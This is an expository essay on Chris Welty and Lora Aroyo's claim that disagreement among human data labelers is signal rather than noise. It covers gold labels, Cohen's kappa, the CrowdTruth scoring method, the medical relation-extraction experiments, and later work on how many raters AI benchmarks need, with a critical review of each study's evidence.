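# Chris Welty's position that rater disagreement is signal, not noise

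## The single correct label and the 2013 challenge to it

Chris Welty is an American computer scientist at Google who argues that when people label the same item differently, the differences carry information. Standard practice in machine learning is to treat such differences as errors and keep one correct answer per item. Welty developed his view with Lora Aroyo, then at VU University Amsterdam, and they first published it in 2012 and 2013, while he was at IBM. He had been on the technical leadership team there for Watson, the question-answering computer that beat the champions of *Jeopardy!*. He moved to Google in 2014 and now works on its Gemini models, including human evaluation of them, according to his Google Research staff page.

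### Gold labels, votes and kappa

Much of machine learning starts with people labeling examples. A rater (also called an "annotator") looks at an item, such as a sentence or an image, and picks a label from a fixed list. The label that developers treat as correct is the gold label, and a collection of items with gold labels is a gold standard, or "ground truth". In training, the model is adjusted until its outputs match the gold labels. In testing, developers run the model on labeled items it has not seen and count how often its output matches the gold label. A bad gold label can therefore do harm twice, because the model may learn a wrong answer in training and developers may count a right answer as an error in testing. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that the field's standard textbooks assume one true label per item.

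Aroyo and Welty (2015) report in *Truth Is a Lie*, a later article on what they call seven myths of annotation, that more than 90 percent of the items in a data set often have only one rater, and that raters overlap on the rest so that their agreement can be checked. When several people label the same item, the simplest way to get one gold label is a plurality vote, which picks the most common answer.

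The case for majority voting is statistical. If an item has one true answer and each rater independently finds it 80 percent of the time, a majority of three raters will be right about 90 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 94 percent. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful social media posts about US elections, relies on this kind of reasoning. It uses the majority label from three workers as the ground truth for each post and scores AI models against it. But the calculation holds only if each item has one true answer. If a sentence has two good readings, extra votes only show which is more popular, and an eight-to-seven split produces the same gold label as a unanimous vote of fifteen.

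Majority voting also changes how good a model looks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that the same language models agreed more closely with the majority label of three human raters than with the individual raters. The gain averaged 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

The usual check on a gold standard is inter-annotator agreement, and its best-known measure is Cohen's kappa, from 1960. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both answer "yes" most of the time will often match by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

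κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If each rater labels 80 percent of sentences "yes," p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84 percent of sentences, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or .50, which means they reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

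Kappa is appealing partly because people can compute it without knowing the right answers. But without those answers, it cannot show that the raters are right, since they may share a misunderstanding. Because kappa is also one number for a whole data set, it can be the same for careless raters who make mistakes throughout and careful raters who disagree over a few hard sentences.

Researchers came to treat low agreement as a fault because they assumed that every item has one right answer. On that assumption, two raters who differ cannot both be right, so either the task was badly defined or the raters were badly trained. The conclusion follows from the assumption, and the argument still has defenders. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, maintain that disagreement is a sign that a task was poorly designed or described, except where researchers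 set out to collect different viewpoints, and that raters should strive for consensus.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a gold set from October 2026 that was made with a very careful version of the procedure. The team wanted an automated judge of AI-written answers about the news, and first had experts with long experience of the subject label examples. When the experts disagreed about an item, a senior expert decided it. When they kept disagreeing on the same standard, the team usually took this as a sign that the definition was ambiguous or the scale didn't fit, and revised it. The team also recognizes cases of "reasonable pluralism", in which competent people simply disagree. Those items go to a larger group of experts and, if that group cannot agree, to a majority vote, so even disagreements the team regards as legitimate end in a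 single label.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They conclude that teams often still rely on agreement as their main signal of quality. They object that problems that look alike in the finished labels can have five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. Better training may fix errors, but it will not make an ambiguous sentence clear.

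### Guidelines that force one reading

Welty and Aroyo came to doubt that each example has a single correct label while they were writing guidelines for annotators. Their task was relation extraction, in which a program reads a sentence and identifies how two things in it are related, for example that penicillin *treats* infection. The work began in the Machine Reading program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In the process described in *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* (Aroyo and Welty, 2013), experts label a few documents separately, compare their answers, add a rule to settle each dispute, and repeat, sometimes for as long as a year. For medical relations, getting kappa above .60 took eight months and ten pages of instructions covering five relations. Experts "argued vehemently" for rival readings, and some of the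 resulting rules were compromises that satisfied hardly anyone.

Their best example comes from the 2002 guidelines for ACE (Automatic Content Extraction), a widely used set of relation data. The sentence is "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." On one clear reading, Lewinsky is not in the capital. But the guidelines included a rule that geographic relations are static, so raters had to mark her as located in the capital. When two raters follow the rule, they agree and kappa rises, but their agreement shows only that both read the rule.

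Other versions of the ACE guidelines also made raters settle on one label. In the *Annotation Guidelines for Relation Detection and Characterization (RDC)* (2004), the phrase "a US marine" could plausibly express either citizenship or employment as the relation between the marine and the country, and raters had to choose employment because it carries more information. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Relations* (2008) set a stricter test, the "Reasonable Reader Rule", which allows a relation only if no reasonable interpretation of the sentence denies it. This rule would stop a rater from placing Lewinsky in the capital at the time of the sentence, the opposite of the 2002 ruling. Raters still had to give one label, though, and doubtful cases were now grouped with clear cases of "no relation".

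The 2008 guidelines also provide some evidence for the traditional view. Under them, raters mark each relation as past, present or future where the text gives evidence of it. With that option, a rater might record that Lewinsky *had been* in the capital, and two people who seemed to disagree could find that they had meant different times. Here the disagreement did point to a gap in the task, which a better set of labels might close. The traditional view has more difficulty with cases where no sensible refinement helps because the sentence does not settle the matter.

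Aroyo and Welty thought such cases were common. They noticed that raters who gave different answers about relations still seemed to understand the underlying article or news story the same way. People live with vagueness, but the formal systems that were to use the labels required precision. In a November 2012 workshop paper on extracting events from text, *Harnessing Disagreement for Event Semantics* (Welty and Aroyo, 2012), the two had already proposed making use of disagreement. According to Aroyo's abstract, they expected the results to include a new way of measuring ground truth and new features for machine learning. The April 2013 report stated the hypothesis in its lasting form, that disagreement "is not noise but signal", and presented the first experimental results. The version at that year's Web Science conference, *Crowd Truth*, named the alternative to a single ground truth.

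### The 2013 experiment

Aroyo and Welty chose 12 relations from UMLS, a large database of medical terms, and searched medical articles on Wikipedia for sentences that mention two terms the database already links. Workers on CrowdFlower, a platform for small paid tasks, saw each sentence with the two terms highlighted. They ticked every relation they thought the sentence expressed between the terms, or else NONE or OTHER. They did not see which relation the database gave, because experts in earlier trials had leaned toward that answer even when the sentence did not express it. The workers got two sentences of general instructions, plus a definition and an example for each relation, instead of ten pages of guidelines.

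In pilot runs, the relative spread of answers looked the same with 15 to 20 workers per sentence as with any larger number up to 50, so the final runs used 15. The final runs covered 90 sentences in three batches of 30. Two medical-relation experts did the same task separately, and two other experts then judged the results. For each sentence, the judges decided whether the most popular relation was the best reading, whether the order of popularity was right, and which of the 12 relations were reasonable readings. A group was scored as correct on a relation if at least one member had picked it and the judges found it reasonable, or if no member had picked it and the judges agreed that it was absent.

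One sentence in the report concerns methylergometrine, a drug "most commonly used to prevent or control excessive bleeding". Of the 15 workers, eight marked TREATS and five marked PREVENTS. The judges accepted both and thought the sentence expressed them equally clearly. A plurality vote would have kept TREATS and discarded PREVENTS, a minority answer worth keeping. But the workers also cast six votes for CAUSES, LOCATION, DIAGNOSE and SYMPTOM, all of which the judges rejected. The disagreement on this sentence therefore included both signal and noise, and the vote counts alone are not enough to tell them apart.

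The results across all the sentences are below. The third row is recalculated from Aroyo and Welty's figures for each relation.

| Measure | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all 12 relations | .81 | .79 |
| ASSOCIATED WITH alone | .87 | .31 |
| Average accuracy, other 11 relations | .80 | .84 |
| Most popular relation is the best reading | .74 | 1.00 |
| Order of popularity is right | .73 | .98 |

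Aroyo and Welty read the first row as evidence that the crowd reproduced the range of reasonable readings better than the experts did, but the second and third rows weaken that interpretation. The crowd's entire lead comes from ASSOCIATED WITH, a catch-all for signs and findings that often appear together, which Aroyo and Welty themselves say should overlap with most of the other relations. An expert who has ticked TREATS may see little point in also ticking ASSOCIATED WITH, and each such omission lowers the expert's score. Aroyo and Welty added ASSOCIATED WITH and three other relations for the final runs, partly to allow more disagreement. Without it the experts lead by about four points, and they do better on seven of the 12 relations.

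The comparison also sets 15 people against two. If a legitimate reading occurs to one person in five, the chance that at least one rater marks it is 36 percent with two raters and 96 percent with 15. A larger panel will cover more readings whether or not its members know any medicine, though it will also collect more stray votes, which count against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking many people than for asking lay people instead of experts.

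The experts were far better at choosing a single answer. Their top choice was always acceptable, while the crowd's was unacceptable for about a quarter of the sentences. Aroyo and Welty trace those failures to sentences in which the same term occurs more than once. In a sentence about pneumonia and streptococcus, 12 of 15 workers chose CAUSES, but the causal claim involved a different mention of pneumonia from the highlighted one. The workers' mistake is understandable, since they were reading the sentence in a natural way, but it is a problem for the hypothesis because there was little disagreement to warn anyone that the answer was wrong. The experts' ranking score of .98 is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because with only two raters there is very little ranking to get wrong.

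To test the claim that a sentence can have several right readings, Aroyo and Welty needed judges to decide which readings were reasonable. This is a weak point, because each decision was itself a single yes-or-no answer. The judges also worked from the distribution of the crowd's votes, so they could see how popular a reading was before they ruled on it. Before the judging, the researchers had removed as spammers the workers who consistently disagreed with the others. Some filter is unavoidable when strangers are paid to do the task, but it means the method treats some disagreement as noise and might exclude a worker whose way of reading is unusual but defensible.

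A fairly modest finding still holds, and I think it is solid. On some sentences, the raters' split reflects a real ambiguity that outside experts recognize. Aroyo and Welty made the stronger claim that disagreement is "strongly correlated" with ambiguity in language, but their tables report accuracies, not this correlation.

They also acknowledged that their approach "can be seen as self-promoting", because it widens the set of answers that count as correct. A program that outputs PREVENTS for the methylergometrine sentence is marked wrong if the gold label is TREATS, but right if both readings are accepted. Its precision (the share of its answers that are correct) then rises even though the program hasn't improved. So a higher score under the new labels is not, by itself, evidence that those labels are better.

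Training a system on the labels and measuring its performance would avoid that circularity, but Aroyo and Welty had not yet done this in April 2013. They wrote that the data would ultimately have to prove suitable for training and evaluating relation extraction systems, and called their early experiments promising. Their follow-up that autumn, *Measuring crowd truth for medical relation extraction* (2013), reported .98 accuracy in detecting low-quality workers. It also reported an F-measure, which combines precision with the share of correct answers found, of .87 in recognizing sentences useful for training. Picking out useful sentences is a step toward a better model, but a decisive test would require training one copy of a program on the crowd's graded answers and another on expert gold labels, then testing both on sentences that neither had seen.

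## From hypothesis to method, 2014 to 2018

By 2015 Aroyo and Welty had widened their argument from medical sentences to all labeling that involves interpretation. They open *Truth Is a Lie* with the claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and "most closely related to agreement and consensus". They then set out seven beliefs about labeling that they call myths, each with some basis in fact:

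1. Every item has one correct label. Raters split between CAUSES and SIDE EFFECT on a sentence linking gadolinium agents, which are dyes for medical scans, to a disease, and experts could not tell which of the two it expressed either.
2. Disagreement is bad. Raters all marked TREATS for "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus". They split over a sentence about the use of DDT on typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics ran short in World War II.
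3. Detailed guidelines help. The UMLS database has a precise definition of MANIFESTATION, but Aroyo and Welty could not find examples of that relation in medical texts.
4. One rater per item is enough. Some sentences had five or six popular readings, more than one person would supply.
5. Experts are better. Medical experts marked CAUSES for a sentence that only mentions a relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease, because they knew that one causes the other. The crowd read it more literally.
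6. All examples are equal. The plain typhus sentence should count for more in training and testing than the DDT sentence.
7. Labels stay valid forever. Raters might have labeled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

The two typhus sentences are the best example. A reader who thinks hard about the DDT sentence can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since a shortage of them would otherwise be no reason to target the insects. A reader who takes the sentence at face value finds no stated relation between the two. Neither reader is mistaken, and their disagreement is a sign that the sentence is poorly suited to teaching a program how people write about treatment.

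Aroyo and Welty had only begun to look into labels that go out of date. In arguing against detailed guidelines, they also don't mention that reviewing disputed cases can make unclear rules clearer, a benefit Pradhan and colleagues (2022) describe in *In Search of Ambiguity*.

Aroyo and Welty also report a trial in which 30 workers labeled each sentence and together chose 91 percent of the labels that the experts chose. The workers' most popular label matched 95 percent of the labels on which the experts agreed. Their 2013 report gave 81 and 85 percent for what appears to be the same trial, and they do not explain the change. As in the 2013 experiment, covering most of the experts' labels is weak evidence of skill when the panel is so large. The figure for the most popular label is more informative, but the experts agreed on only 30 percent of the sentences, presumably the easier ones.

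The examples in *Truth Is a Lie* show that some items have several reasonable readings. The paper also makes the much stronger claim that no item has a single true reading, or as Aroyo and Welty put it, that there is "more than one truth for every example". Their data count against this, since every rater gave the plain typhus sentence the same label. They also do not treat truth as consensus when they assess results. In 2013, 12 of 15 workers agreed on a label for the pneumonia sentence, and Aroyo and Welty still counted it as an error. Their claim that the experts were wrong about hemophilia also assumes there is a fact about what the sentence expresses, regardless of what the experts agree on.

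In a talk at the 2017 SEMANTiCS conference, Welty (2017) tied the strong claim to the history of AI. He argued that the field had to stop picturing machines as perfect rational thinkers. Thinking depends on perception, he said, and perception is imperfect, so knowledge and reasoning are "inherently subjective and ambiguous". That conclusion does not follow, because a thermometer can be inaccurate while the room still has one temperature. But the labeling method that he and Aroyo were developing needs only the modest claim.

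### Three sources of disagreement

The 2013 experiment had not shown how to separate signal from noise in the crowd's minority votes. Aroyo, Welty and their colleagues developed CrowdTruth to do this, starting from a triangular diagram in *The Meaning of Meaning*, a 1923 book by C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards. The triangle links a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it. In labeling, these become the sentence, the label and the rater, and a problem with any of them can produce disagreement. In the conference keynote *Disrupting the Semantic Comfort Zone*, Aroyo (2017) described the possible causes as an ambiguous example, a worker who "isn't doing the right thing" and an unclear task.

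Finding the cause of a disagreement takes a pattern of answers, because a single disputed answer could come from the sentence, the rater or the label. If raters who usually agree split on one sentence, the sentence is probably unclear. If one rater differs from the rest on sentence after sentence, the rater is more likely the cause. If raters split wherever a label comes up, the label may be poorly defined, or it may overlap with another label, as CAUSES does with SIDE EFFECT. The method therefore needs many raters per sentence and many sentences per rater.

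### Scoring a sentence

CrowdTruth records each rater's answer as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every label the rater ticked. In the medical task the row has 14 places, for 12 relations plus NONE and OTHER. Adding up all the raters' rows gives the sentence vector, which is simply the number of votes for each label. The sentence-relation score is the cosine of the angle between this vector and a "unit vector" that has a 1 for the relation in question and zeros elsewhere. The formula comes down to:

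score(s, r) = votes for r / √(sum of the squared votes for every label)

The score is 1 if raters chose only relation r, and 0 if nobody chose it. A sentence's clarity is its highest score for any relation, and Aroyo and Welty use it to give clearer sentences more weight.

In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016) give the example of a sentence that describes a bone disease as a complication of kidney failure. Workers cast ten votes for CAUSES, two for SYMPTOM and one each for DIAGNOSE, LOCATION and ASSOCIATED WITH. Each relation's score is its number of votes divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. CAUSES therefore scores 10/√107, or about 0.97, SYMPTOM 0.19 and the other three about 0.10 each.

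The methylergometrine sentence from 2013 is a closer case. TREATS had eight votes and PREVENTS five, and the four labels the judges rejected had two, two, one and one. The scores are 0.80 for TREATS, just over 0.50 for PREVENTS and about 0.20 or less for the rest. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep both good readings, though PREVENTS only barely, and drop the four bad ones.

The score does not behave like the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, which is how Aroyo and Welty view it. If all 15 raters tick both TREATS and PREVENTS, they agree completely, yet each label scores only 15/√450, or about 0.71. A low score can therefore mean either that the raters disagreed or that the sentence clearly expresses two relations. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) removed this problem by replacing the cosine with the share of raters who chose the label, giving more weight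 to better raters.

### Raters who sincerely disagree

To weight raters by quality, the team had to get around a circularity. A split vote is evidence of an unclear sentence only if the raters were careful, and it is evidence of careless raters only if the sentence was clear. Dumitrache and colleagues therefore compute the quality of items, raters and labels together. For an item u, and all pairs of raters i and j who labeled it,

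item quality(u) = Σ (similarity of i's and j's answers × q_i × q_j) / Σ (q_i × q_j)

Here q is a rater's quality, and the similarity is again a cosine, now between two raters' answers. A rater's quality is their average agreement with other individual raters multiplied by their average agreement with everyone else's combined answers. Clear items count for more in both averages. Label quality is the chance that if one rater picks the label for an item, another will too. All the scores start at 1, and the program recalculates each from the others until they hardly change.

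The method judges a rater's quality entirely by agreement with other raters. A careless worker and a sincere dissenter can give the same pattern of answers, so the method may discount the dissenter. Weighting by clarity is one response, because a rater who differs from the others on an unclear sentence is penalized little. Another is to look for like-minded raters. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty label a worker low quality only if that worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. CrowdTruth 2.0 keeps the measure of agreement between individuals, which its developers describe as useful for "identifying communities of thought".

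This protects occasional dissenters more than frequent ones. Suppose 15 people label the same items, choosing one label each, and on one item in ten, three of them choose one label while the other 12 choose another. After one round of the CrowdTruth 2.0 calculation, the minority's share on those items falls from 20 percent to about 18. If the same three dissent together on every item, their share drops below 1 percent. A researcher could still spot the group in the pairwise agreement figures, but the formula averages each member's agreement over all the other raters, so agreeing with two of them barely raises a member's score. A lone rater who dissents on every item gets a quality score of zero.

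This drawback may be acceptable for medical sentences, since someone who never agrees with anyone is more likely to be clicking at random than to have a special insight. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) write in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* that they want to catch workers in "constant disagreement" without penalizing disagreement with the majority. Their main rule flags workers whose agreement falls outside the standard deviation for the task, and they check a sample by hand. That rule is fairly blunt, because if agreement follows a bell curve, about one worker in six will fall that far below the average on any one measure, even if none are careless. They also require workers who answer that no label fits to type a reason, which seems safer because it removes a shortcut for spammers and lets sincere dissenters explain their answer.

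### Training a program on the labels

In 2013 Aroyo and Welty had not yet trained a program on their labels. Dumitrache and colleagues did so with 3,984 sentences from medical abstracts. Their baseline was a set of automatic labels for every sentence from distant supervision, a method that assumes any sentence containing two terms linked in a database, such as antibiotics and typhus, expresses that link. One expert, a third-year medical student who had just taken the US licensing exam, also labeled 975 of the sentences. The researchers paid 15 crowd workers to label each sentence and kept at least ten workers per sentence after removing spammers.

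The program accepted a weight for each training example, but it also needed each example labeled as positive or negative, so the team split the crowd's scores at 0.5. A score above the cutoff marked a positive example and served as its weight. They subtracted 1 from scores below the cutoff, so a relation with a score of 0.36 became -0.64, a negative example with a weight of 0.64. They trained a separate copy of the program on each set of labels, including one set that used a single random worker per sentence. The results below are F1 scores, the standard form of the F-measure.

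| Training labels | CAUSES, 975 sentences | TREATS, 975 sentences | CAUSES, 3,984 sentences | TREATS, 3,984 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | .642 | .854 | .640 | .880 |
| One expert | .638 | .832 | – | – |
| Automatic baseline | .575 | .856 | .619 | .736 |
| One crowd worker | .483 | .811 | – | – |

On the smaller set, the top three scores for TREATS do not differ significantly. For CAUSES, the team reports a significant difference between the crowd and the experts (p = .016), but it probably favors the experts. The significance test compares right and wrong answers instead of F1 scores, and the program trained on crowd labels appears to have made more mistakes. It found more of the causal sentences than the program trained on expert labels (.743 against .604), but a smaller share of the sentences it picked out were causal (.565 against .672). These averages imply roughly 83 mistakes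 for every 100 causal sentences in the test, against about 69 for the program trained on expert labels.

On the full set, the crowd labels clearly beat the automatic ones for TREATS. The baseline's score fell from .856 to .736 with more data. Dumitrache and colleagues suspect that the program had come to rely on the types of terms, since a drug and a disease in the same sentence usually mean treatment, and that ambiguous sentences in the larger set then confused it. A crowd was also more practical than experts, who had too little time to label the larger set. One expert cost $2.00 per sentence, while fifteen crowd workers cost a total of $0.66.

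The comparison with the experts was uneven in other ways. An expert's mistake went straight into the training data, while the other workers could usually outvote one worker's mistake. Workers also chose from the whole list of relations, but each expert saw the relation from the database and decided whether the sentence expressed it. This format may have caused some of the experts' errors, as it had biased experts toward answering yes in the trials before 2013.

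The test also left out sentences on which the theory matters most. The team used the shared label where the crowd and the expert agreed, chose the label itself where they disagreed, and removed 47 sentences it could not decide on. One was about whether acetaminophen would prevent the pain of an immunization. The team acknowledges that removing them put CrowdTruth at a disadvantage, because it had designed the method for ambiguous cases.

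They also tried scoring that accounts for how clearly each sentence expresses a relation. They weighted each sentence that expresses the relation by its sentence-relation score, and every other sentence by 1 minus that score. Every program's F1 score went up. On the smaller set, for example, the CAUSES score of the program trained on crowd labels rose from .642 to .687. The programs had evidently made more of their mistakes on sentences where the crowd's support for the correct label was weak. That fits the hypothesis in Aroyo's keynote that examples people disagree about are also harder for machines, and it is more direct evidence that disagreement is signal than the comparison with the experts.

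### Disagreement or simply more raters

Dumitrache and colleagues infer from the improvement over the baseline that the weights helped. But the crowd labels differed from the automatic ones both in coming from people and in carrying weights. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed another training set with plain majority labels from the same workers. The poor results for a single worker show only that many workers are better than one, which a defender of majority voting would also expect.

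The 2018 comparison comes closer to an answer, although it tests the labels rather than a program trained on them. Dumitrache and colleagues combined the same workers' answers by CrowdTruth and by majority vote. On the 975 medical sentences, CrowdTruth had an F1 score of .908, against .847 for majority vote. It also scored higher in recognizing which events tweets were about (.955 to .932), marking events in news sentences (.956 to .544) and describing sounds (.843 to .450). CrowdTruth scored higher whatever the number of workers, so a larger crowd does not explain the difference.

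CrowdTruth's results may come from a lower threshold for accepting a label. A majority label needed votes from half the workers or, failing that, the most votes, while the team tried a range of cutoffs for CrowdTruth and reported the best one. For medical sentences this was 0.6, which a label can reach with only 43 percent of the votes when raters split between two labels. CrowdTruth found more of the correct labels (recall of .962 against .781) but also accepted more wrong ones (precision of .860 against .924), which is consistent with a lower threshold. Aroyo and Welty wanted to let in minority readings, but a simple vote count with a cutoff of, say, 40 percent might have done the same, and the team did not report testing one.

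The result also depends on who decides which labels are correct. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one of the researchers chose the label. When the team used the medical experts' labels alone as the standard, majority voting did essentially as well as CrowdTruth. For the sounds, the team accepted every label left after removing the spammers, so keeping more labels could only improve a method's score.

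The best cutoffs ranged from 0.6 for medical relations down to 0.1 for sounds and 0.05 for news events. One worker heard a balloon popping where another heard a gunshot, and both descriptions were reasonable. A majority vote discards most of the right answers when there can be many, but loses much less when the question is narrow, as with medical relations.

A later survey, *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma and colleagues, 2021), provides better evidence on training. It compared programs trained on gold or combined labels with programs trained on "soft" labels, which keep the spread of the raters' answers. Soft labels did better when a data set was large and had many judgments per item from good raters. Otherwise, using gold and soft labels together generally worked best in tests that allowed one right answer per item. Data sets with a single rater for most items, which Aroyo and Welty criticized,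 have no spread of answers to keep.

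## Disagreement in testing AI models, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Welty turned from collecting labels to measuring models with them. The labels in a test set come from a handful of raters, and a different handful would have given somewhat different ones. Yet when one model scores higher than another on the same test set, developers usually conclude that it is better. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) compares a test set to a measuring instrument. Scientists report the precision of their instruments along with their readings, but researchers commonly publish AI scores without reporting the precision of the test set.

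Welty and colleagues use the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers usually average the ratings for each pair, then check how closely a program's ranking of the pairs matches the ranking by average. An average can hide wide disagreement. "Precedent" and "antecedent" averaged 6.04, but individual ratings ran from 0 to 9.5. The rank correlations for four programs were .739, .784, .810 and .841, where 1 is a perfect match. When Welty and colleagues scored the programs against one rater at a time, each program's results varied so much between raters that no two programs differed significantly.

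Welty and colleagues conclude that WS353 cannot measure the differences between the four programs, which seems too strong. Their figures match a test that assumes each program was compared with different raters. All four were compared with the same raters, so a rater who is hard to match lowers every program's score, and a paired test would cancel that effect. Welty and colleagues collected the ratings twice more. The best program's score fell from .841 to .748 and then .670, but the four programs ranked in the same order both times. The reruns do show that scores from different panels cannot be compared, since the weakest program scored higher on the original ratings than the strongest did on the last set.

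*Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which Aroyo and Welty co-wrote, presents a more general way to check whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance. A model may come out ahead because of the items that happen to be in the test, or because of the answers that the raters and the models happened to give on each item. The team wanted a p-value that accounts for both. This is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a lead significant when the p-value is below .05. To estimate it, the team pools the two models' answers to each item, randomly reassigns them to two imaginary models, and records the difference in score. Repeating this many times shows how large a lead chance alone can produce.

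They generated artificial answers from known distributions, five for each of 1,000 items, so that they could calculate the true p-value and see which estimates to trust. When the models were close, methods that used one answer per item generally did worse. For one small difference between models, the best estimate from the first answer alone was off by .063, more than the .05 significance threshold, while the best estimate from all five answers was off by .002. The method they recommend resamples the items but keeps each item's five answers unchanged, so some of the improvement may come from having more answers. *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, a 2023 workshop paper by the same four researchers, added that telling similar models apart takes more raters than developers usually hire.

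### What a plurality vote hides

The number of raters a test needs also depends on how it scores the models. Suppose raters split 60/40 on whether a comment is toxic. Over many tries, model A answers "toxic" 60 percent of the time and model B 95 percent. The most common answer is "toxic" for the raters and for both models, so by plurality vote both models are correct.

Total variation separates them. It adds up the absolute differences between the raters' shares and the model's:

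A: |0.60 − 0.60| + |0.40 − 0.40| = 0

B: |0.60 − 0.95| + |0.40 − 0.05| = 0.70

(Many textbooks halve the sum, which would give B 0.35.) Model A's output matches the raters' split exactly, while B's barely reflects that two people in five disagree.

This calculation assumes that the tester knows the true shares, which takes many raters. With one rater and one answer from the model, the two answers either match or don't. Model A matches a random rater with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Model B matches with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, because it nearly always gives the popular answer. B would therefore score better on average in a test with one rater per item, by both accuracy and total variation. The table shows the average total variation in this example when the raters and each model give K answers.

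| K | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.70 |

Model A is slightly ahead with two raters and well ahead with ten. Its score at K = 10 is still above zero because two samples of ten raters from the same population rarely split exactly alike. Accuracy never shows that A is better, since the two models tie when there are enough raters.

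### Items or raters

Ratings cost money, so more raters per item usually means fewer items. A budget of 1,000 ratings could pay for one rater on each of 1,000 items or 20 raters on each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a paper Homan and Welty co-wrote, used a simulation to find the best division:

1. Take a real data set with several ratings per item and fit a statistical model to it, which describes how often raters agree and how they split when they don't.
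2. Draw N artificial items from this model, with K answers to each. These answers stand in for the raters.
3. Draw model A's answers from the same distributions, so that A is as good as a model can be. Draw model B's from distributions disturbed by an amount ε (epsilon), which makes B slightly worse.
4. Score both models against the raters and record A's lead.
5. Mix the two models' answers at random and score them again, many times, to see what leads luck produces.
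6. Calculate the p-value, then repeat with other values of N and K to find the smallest budget that detects A's lead at p < .05.

The data sets included DICES, in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and Toxicity, which has 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each. D3code covers offensive language, and Jobs contains tweets about work. The table lists the smallest successful budgets at ε = 0.3, with the value of K that produced the lowest p-value at that budget.

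| Data set | Plurality accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, K = 1 | 500 ratings, K = 80 |
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 | 1,000 ratings, K = 120 |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, K = 2 | 1,000 ratings, K = 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings, K = 1 | 250 ratings, K = 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings, K = 100 | 250 ratings, K = 240 |

Accuracy usually works best with one or two raters per item because a plurality vote hides B's mistakes along with the raters' disagreement. If B gives a stray answer one time in ten, that answer will sometimes appear when B is sampled once, but it will almost never be the most common of 100 answers. In one set of runs based on Toxicity, each with 2,500 ratings, A beat B on accuracy 86 percent of the time at K = 1 but only 23 percent of the time at K = 250, which left ten items.

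Question 3 of the Jobs data, which has twelve possible answers, is an exception. In simulations where one answer was more common than the others, the best K for accuracy rose from 1 with two possible answers to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. A single rater's answer is probably a poorer guide to the most common answer when there are many possible answers.

The results for total variation are harder to put into practice than they look because they rely on so few items. On DICES, 500 ratings at K = 80 cover only six conversations. The Toxicity result corresponds to about eight comments, and the result for question 3 of the Jobs data to a single tweet. Tests this small can work in the simulation because B's faults fall on the items at random, so any few items are fairly typical. A real chatbot might handle most subjects well but give dangerous advice about one medicine, which a test of six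 conversations would probably miss.

The best K also depends on the aim. The p-value indicates whether A leads at all, while a confidence interval gives a range for the size of the lead. Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest intervals for total variation with about five to seven raters per item on DICES, Toxicity and D3code. On DICES, the budget would cover 71 conversations with seven raters each, which seems a much more sensible test set.

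The advice to use one rater per item when measuring accuracy depends on the kind of mistake B makes, and the team acknowledges that it did not test other kinds of noise. In the 60/40 example, B is overconfident, and a larger test with one rater per item would only make the wrong winner look more certain.

### The advice to use more than 10 raters

Korn and Welty (2026) presented these results to a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research post of March 31, 2026. They write that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results "often need more than 10 raters per item". That seems to conflict with a table in which accuracy mostly does best at K = 1 or 2.

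The advice applies to measures of the spread of opinion. Korn and Welty say that someone who only wants to know whether a model matches the majority should generally add items instead of raters. They compare the choice to judging a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. They call the broad approach the forest and the deep one the tree. They end by urging the field to move from the forest to the tree.

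The simulation alone cannot support that last step, because it does not show what a developer ought to measure. If a spam filter has to block or deliver each message, the most common judgment may be all its developer needs. But if a model is supposed to warn moderators that a comment will divide people, the split matters. Korn and Welty's case for the tree depends on their view that the split matters for many important questions, such as whether a message has harmful intent.

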